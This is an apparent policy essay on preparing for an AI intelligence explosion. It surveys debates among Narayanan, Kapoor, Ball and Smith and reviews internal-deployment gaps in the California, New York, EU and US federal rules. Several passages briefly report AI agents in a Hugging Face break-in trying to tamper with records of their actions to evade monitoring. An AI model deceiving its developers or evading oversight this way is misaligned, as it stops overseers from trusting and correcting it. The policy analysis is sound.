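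Whether attention to an intelligence explosion crowds out other AI policy work depends on what that attention involves. If a ministry has only ten people who understand AI and three of them spend a year on war games about superintelligence, only seven are left to handle fraud, discrimination and everything else. But an inspector who reads companies' incident reports is dealing with present harms and looking for signs of an explosion at the same time.

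### Slow diffusion and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which inflated the test results. After failures like this, hospitals have good reason to move slowly, even if newer models are more capable.

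Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say their argument about slow effects would still apply if AI research progressed very rapidly. The argument is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion, because it concerns what would follow one. Their doubts about the explosion itself are more tentative. They think a gradual increase in automation is more likely than a sudden moment of recursive self-improvement, but they do not rule out a sudden moment.

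The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) predicts slow change and unpredictable harms, so it recommends resilience, which means being able to limit the damage from a shock and recover. Its examples are screening synthetic biology orders and helping schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software. It argues for this over nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Countries could restrict nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and competitors can match the leading systems within months. If nonproliferation is the main defence, a single leak or a cheaper way to train models could defeat it.

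Slow diffusion is good evidence about AI's effects on jobs but offers much less protection from attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI, so their case on attacks depends on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. An intelligence explosion also requires very little diffusion, because it is enough for a single company to adopt AI for its own research, as Anthropic is already doing.

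The Hugging Face incident exposed another gap, because it happened during internal testing, before any customer had the system. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that they paid too little attention to risks during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

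They argue that another part of their view has held up, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, so society was warned in time to respond. This is reassuring if progress remains gradual. In an intelligence explosion, the time between the first clumsy incident and a competent one could be much shorter, and resilience takes years to build.

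Even if both sides prepare, they still disagree about competition and open models, which anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support them as ways to spread knowledge and defences widely. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course. But some of these choices are hard to reverse, because a government cannot recall an open model that people have already copied.

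### Who would hold the controls

Restrictions can strengthen the leading companies. If a licence is expensive, these companies can afford it more easily than a new competitor can, and the public comes to depend on fewer models. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that one worm could infect huge numbers of them. Restrictions would also make it harder for outside researchers to study the most advanced systems.

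Governments may also misuse their powers or gradually extend them. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed most of the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who favours extraordinary powers over AI to say in advance where those powers would end.

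Chan and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. They suggest applying the strictest requirements mainly to companies with the most capable systems. This would spare most small firms, but it would not stop officials from favouring one of the large ones. Having no oversight is also dangerous, because a company that went through an intelligence explosion unobserved could gain more power than any licence would give it. Reporting rules are the safest place to start, since the power to demand documents gives officials much less control over a company than the power to stop its research.

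Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes two kinds of recursion in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as iron tools helped smiths produce more iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and develops its successor by itself. Ball thinks METR found weak recursion at Anthropic. He would outlaw handing control of AI development to AI, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because companies need AI to monitor other AI systems and do safety research.

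The distinction is useful, but a company could move from one kind to the other without an obvious break. If AI proposes, runs and evaluates every experiment and a manager approves the results in a few minutes, the manager is formally in charge but may not understand what they are approving. A law against strong recursion would need a way to test whether human control is real. Auditors inside the company could probably do this better than officials reading its public statements.

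### Noah Smith's objection

The economist Noah Smith thinks both sides are arguing about the wrong event. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), he reasons that if some level of ability sets off an explosion, AI will eventually reach that level. Halving the pace of progress would only delay the explosion from, say, 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and like Vernor Vinge, he considers a halt impossible. He also doesn't expect safety researchers to keep up once an explosion starts.

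In Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith criticizes the proposal to "pace the frontier". By his account, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for a coordinated slowdown so that work on preventing risks could catch up.

Smith underrates the value of delay. A country that starts setting up an inspectorate at the end of 2026 and needs three years to finish would be a year late for an explosion at the end of 2028 but a year early for one at the end of 2030. He also assumes that nobody can slow the explosion once it begins. In the growth model with $\lambda$ equal to 1, cutting the number of artificial researchers to a tenth makes every doubling of software quality take ten times as long. A government that could limit the chips available for automated research could therefore slow an explosion, although secret projects and foreign competitors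 would make this difficult.

Smith also argues that ordinary progress is already fast enough to be dangerous. AI went from failing at simple addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, whether or not an intelligence explosion occurs.

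But speed still matters to anyone writing rules. If a law takes two years to pass and AI progress is ten times faster than today, the law will take effect after the equivalent of twenty years of progress at today's pace. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson argues that an explosion would speed things up just when caution is most important. Smith is right, though, that governments should not make all their preparations depend on an explosion. If steady progress is nearly as dangerous, measures that work in both cases become more valuable.

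### Measures that both sides accept

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint statement by people from opposing camps, including Narayanan, Kapoor and Kokotajlo. They agree that developers should disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test leading systems, and that the law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. They also want governments to hire people who can follow the technology. All of them think very rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it will happen.

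Ball also supports auditors inside the largest companies and public reports of worrying incidents. Naam doubts there will be an explosion but agrees that people need better data. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi calls a plan bad if it fails when self-improvement arrives in 2027 or if it fails when self-improvement takes longer. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that still work if their assumptions are wrong, although thezvi is far more worried than they are.

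A stricter test is to set the probability of an explosion to zero and see which measures are still worth having:

| Measure | Value if an explosion comes | Value if none comes | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal automation and incidents | Early warning | Evidence about changes in skilled work and security failures | Leaked trade secrets, misleading indicators |
| Auditors inside companies | Quick checks on what companies say | Checks on ordinary safety promises | Auditors who become too close to the company |
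| Better medical and cyber defences | Less damage from AI-assisted attacks | Less damage from other attacks and from natural diseases | Wasted money |
| Speed limit on capabilities | More time to respond | Little, apart from more time to adapt to ordinary progress | Delayed benefits, favouritism |
| Limits on who may build advanced AI | Fewer dangerous projects to watch | Little, apart from less misuse for a few months | Concentrated power, a single point of failure |

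Reporting passes this test fairly easily. AI companies are among the first to use their own products for difficult work, so their records could show other industries what to expect. Incident reports would also be useful now. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm, but other companies could learn from them before similar faults cause harm.

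Good reports would also be valuable to sceptics, because they could show that an explosion is not coming. If AI took over a growing share of the research for several years but models kept improving at the same pace, governments could reasonably abandon the more expensive preparations.

Much of this value would depend on the choice of indicators. The share of code that AI writes is easy to report but is a poor measure of the pace of research, and companies could raise it by having AI write more code than they need. Changes in algorithmic efficiency and the division of spending between people and chips are more informative but more commercially sensitive. Companies could give the details confidentially to a regulator and publish a summary, although the Asterisk group also wants information to reach the public quickly.

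Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety research, even though people on both sides of the debate supported all three.

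## What governments and international bodies have done

Governments take AI that builds AI more seriously than they did in 2016, when the White House concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy. Several official documents now mention such AI, and a European code calls for companies to test for it. But legislators wrote most current rules to address other dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and those rules would make sense even if an intelligence explosion were impossible.

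### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is the closest thing to an official scientific assessment. More than 100 independent experts contributed to it, and its advisory panel included nominees from more than 30 countries and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. According to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* page, it makes no specific policy recommendations. It is therefore better evidence of what experts from many countries can agree on than of what their governments intend to do.

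They agree on little about automated AI research. The report cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made from 2018 to 2024, three times the earlier pace. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI does better than human researchers on projects lasting a month. They thus thought that such a system would more than double the chance of this acceleration, but would probably not be enough to bring it about.

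METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled makes 8% look low, though METR used a more recent period as its baseline.

The report describes the evidence on research automation as mixed. AI agents outperformed people on two-hour research engineering tasks but did worse on eight-hour ones. The report says there is "minimal empirical understanding" of how AI feeds back into AI research, but warns that if each advance makes the next one easier, decades of progress could happen in years.

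These judgements are based on evidence published before December 2025, and some quickly went out of date. The report projected that by 2027 AI might complete software tasks lasting several hours with 80% reliability. METR published a result of just over three hours in May 2026.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set out four scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Progress could stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. It could slow, as the discovery of antibiotics did, or stay rapid, as progress in computer chips did for five decades. In the fourth scenario, it accelerates, as DNA sequencing did, and AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, partly because it contributes increasingly to its own development.

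The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, so it accepts that something like AGI could exist by 2030. But it gives no probabilities, and almost any outcome would fit one of the scenarios. Even in the fastest scenario, AI would only be comparable to a human remote worker, which is far short of superintelligence.

The report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. It calls contingency planning for several scenarios essential, which is a milder form of the argument for preparing for an intelligence explosion.

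### Rules for AI that stays inside the company

An intelligence explosion would probably begin with systems that no customer had ever used. Lawyers call the use of AI only within the company that built it internal deployment, and many rules take effect only when a company releases a product. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared how the main American and European rules treat it. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, with its code of practice, differ as follows:

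| Rules | Cover AI used only inside the company? | Name automated AI research? | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Yes | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Yes | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk |
| EU, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Disputed | Yes | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

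*California SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

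The definitions and reporting duties in SB 53 do not mention self-improvement or the automation of AI research. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An AI model must also contribute to the incident by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

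If a company's internal AI agents doubled the speed of its research while obeying every instruction, the company could probably report truthfully that it had found no catastrophic risk, and the state would learn nothing about the acceleration.

The public would learn even less, because lawmakers removed assessments of internal models from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic, which was earning about $65 billion a year in September, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on safety incidents, but the report can include only anonymised and combined information.

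New York copied most of California's provisions. Its amended law, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), lets a developer replace the quarterly schedule only if the regulator agrees. According to Kwon and Casper, the law also requires large developers to register with the state, but it lacks California's protections for whistleblowers.

New York's experience also shows how long even a fairly modest law can take. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and the two then agreed on amendments, which the governor signed in March 2026. The law will take effect about a year and a half after it first passed the legislature.

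It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in counts as a critical safety incident under California's definitions. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The break-in might qualify as the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, because the agents tried to tamper with the records of their actions. But the deception must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The European code is much clearer. If it covers the model, the company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that the model was involved.

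### What the European rules say about AI research

*Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act lists models "self-replicating" or "training other models" among the risks. A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duties by itself. The publication Transformer described the Act as highlighting automated AI research as a key concern. This overstates its prominence, since the phrase is part of a long list that also includes disinformation and discrimination.

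The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes further. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the Act. It lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" as a source of systemic risk (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Companies that sign must describe how they use a model to develop other models and outline how they plan to improve it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.

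These questions come closer to recursive self-improvement than anything in the two state laws. METR's example of a company safety plan, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), names self-improvement as a possible cause of losing control.

It is less clear whether the European rules cover internal systems. Pistillo calls this an open question but makes a good case that they can. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". It exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, and research done before a system goes into service. Kwon and Casper think the scientific exemption should not cover companies that use AI to speed up their commercial model development.

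AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues instead that models used only for internal research fall outside the code, because the Act regulates only models on the European market. But the Commission's guidelines, which Pistillo quotes, give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. The code's glossary also defines "use" to include use by the company that signed it. These texts make Pistillo's reading more convincing, though regulators and courts have yet to test it.

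A company might also let only its staff in California use its best model and argue that it was not using the model "in the Union". Pistillo observes that nobody knows how officials will interpret those words. The European code, which deals with automated research, may therefore not apply to the systems that matter most. California's law clearly covers internal systems but does not address automated research.

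Kwon and Casper point out that even if the code does apply, a company owes regulators a detailed report only when it places a model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, officials would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

Companies that sign the code may continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, both before and after release. But each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. A company that set no limit on the speed of automated research would have no reason under those criteria to slow down.

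### Why the gap matters for an explosion

Customers, journalists and outside researchers can discover what an AI system does only once the company releases it. For internal systems, regulators depend on what the company chooses or has to disclose. Kwon and Casper contrast this with medicine, where American drug companies must submit detailed plans and results to regulators before and during trials. AI companies also use internal versions with fewer safeguards, including some that comply with any request, and may let them run code or start training new models.

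Timing is also a problem. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, yet the company could treat each change as too small to disclose. Neither state law defines how much internal use counts as "extensive", the point at which a company must review its risk assessments and safeguards.

A report every three months may be frequent enough while progress is steady. If progress were ten times faster, each report would cover as much progress as now takes two and a half years. Even during the jump in largely autonomous research at Anthropic between March and August 2026, only one or two such reports would have appeared.

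More frequent reports would help little if they covered the wrong things. Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in internal research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. An annual figure for how much faster each company's models were improving would be more useful for detecting an intelligence explosion than a weekly statement that no catastrophe had occurred.

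### The American federal government

In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a memorandum directing the Department of Commerce to focus on testing several dangerous capabilities. According to Pistillo, one was the ability to "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". This refers directly to AI building AI, but the wording suggests a worry that dangerous models could produce other dangerous models. It does not address how fast AI as a whole would improve.

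The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would direct officials to evaluate whether AI systems scheme against people or could "exceed human oversight or operational control". Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and models on request. This would allow officials to inspect AI systems much more deeply than California can with the summaries it receives.

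Kwon and Casper find a serious flaw in the bill. It defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access to a system, and it is enforced mainly by a ban on deploying systems that do not comply. A company could therefore keep a powerful research system to itself for years without triggering the ban. Officials could request information about the system, but only if they knew which company to ask. Requiring companies to register, as in New York, would partly solve this, but officials would still not know what systems a registered company was running.

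Of these measures, only the Biden memorandum and the European texts single out AI that develops other AI. They call for testing or disclosure, but none of them limits how quickly a company may automate its research. The other measures address the risks of AI more generally. California's decision to regulate internal use is evidence that its lawmakers take the danger of losing control seriously, but it gives little indication of whether they expect an intelligence explosion.

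### The international response in autumn 2026

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A year is very fast for international diplomacy, but AI may advance faster. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, perhaps before the deadline. Rules also take time to apply once agreed. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began almost 14 months after it adopted the AI Act, and a similar delay after November 2027 would last until January 2029. That would still leave plenty of time if full automation arrives around 2040, Ege Erdil's median date.

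A smaller group had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. It consisted of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

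Shared alerts could help other companies after an event such as the Hugging Face break-in. They would be less useful for spotting an intelligence explosion, because a steady rise in the amount of research AI does is not an incident. Outside testing could reveal such a rise if it covered internal systems, but the words "where appropriate" make such testing easy to avoid.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so the governments with the most direct power over them made no commitment. The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic matter more than those of most countries because these companies control systems that could start an intelligence explosion. But companies can abandon a commitment more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

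At the United Nations that autumn, President Donald Trump also rejected global control of AI. His objection was to who would hold the power, so it is compatible with strict rules at home. A government could believe an intelligence explosion was likely and still refuse to let an international body supervise its companies, especially if it thought the country that led the explosion would gain a decisive advantage. A global framework without the United States would have no direct authority over American companies' research, although the EU could still set conditions for selling the resulting models in Europe.
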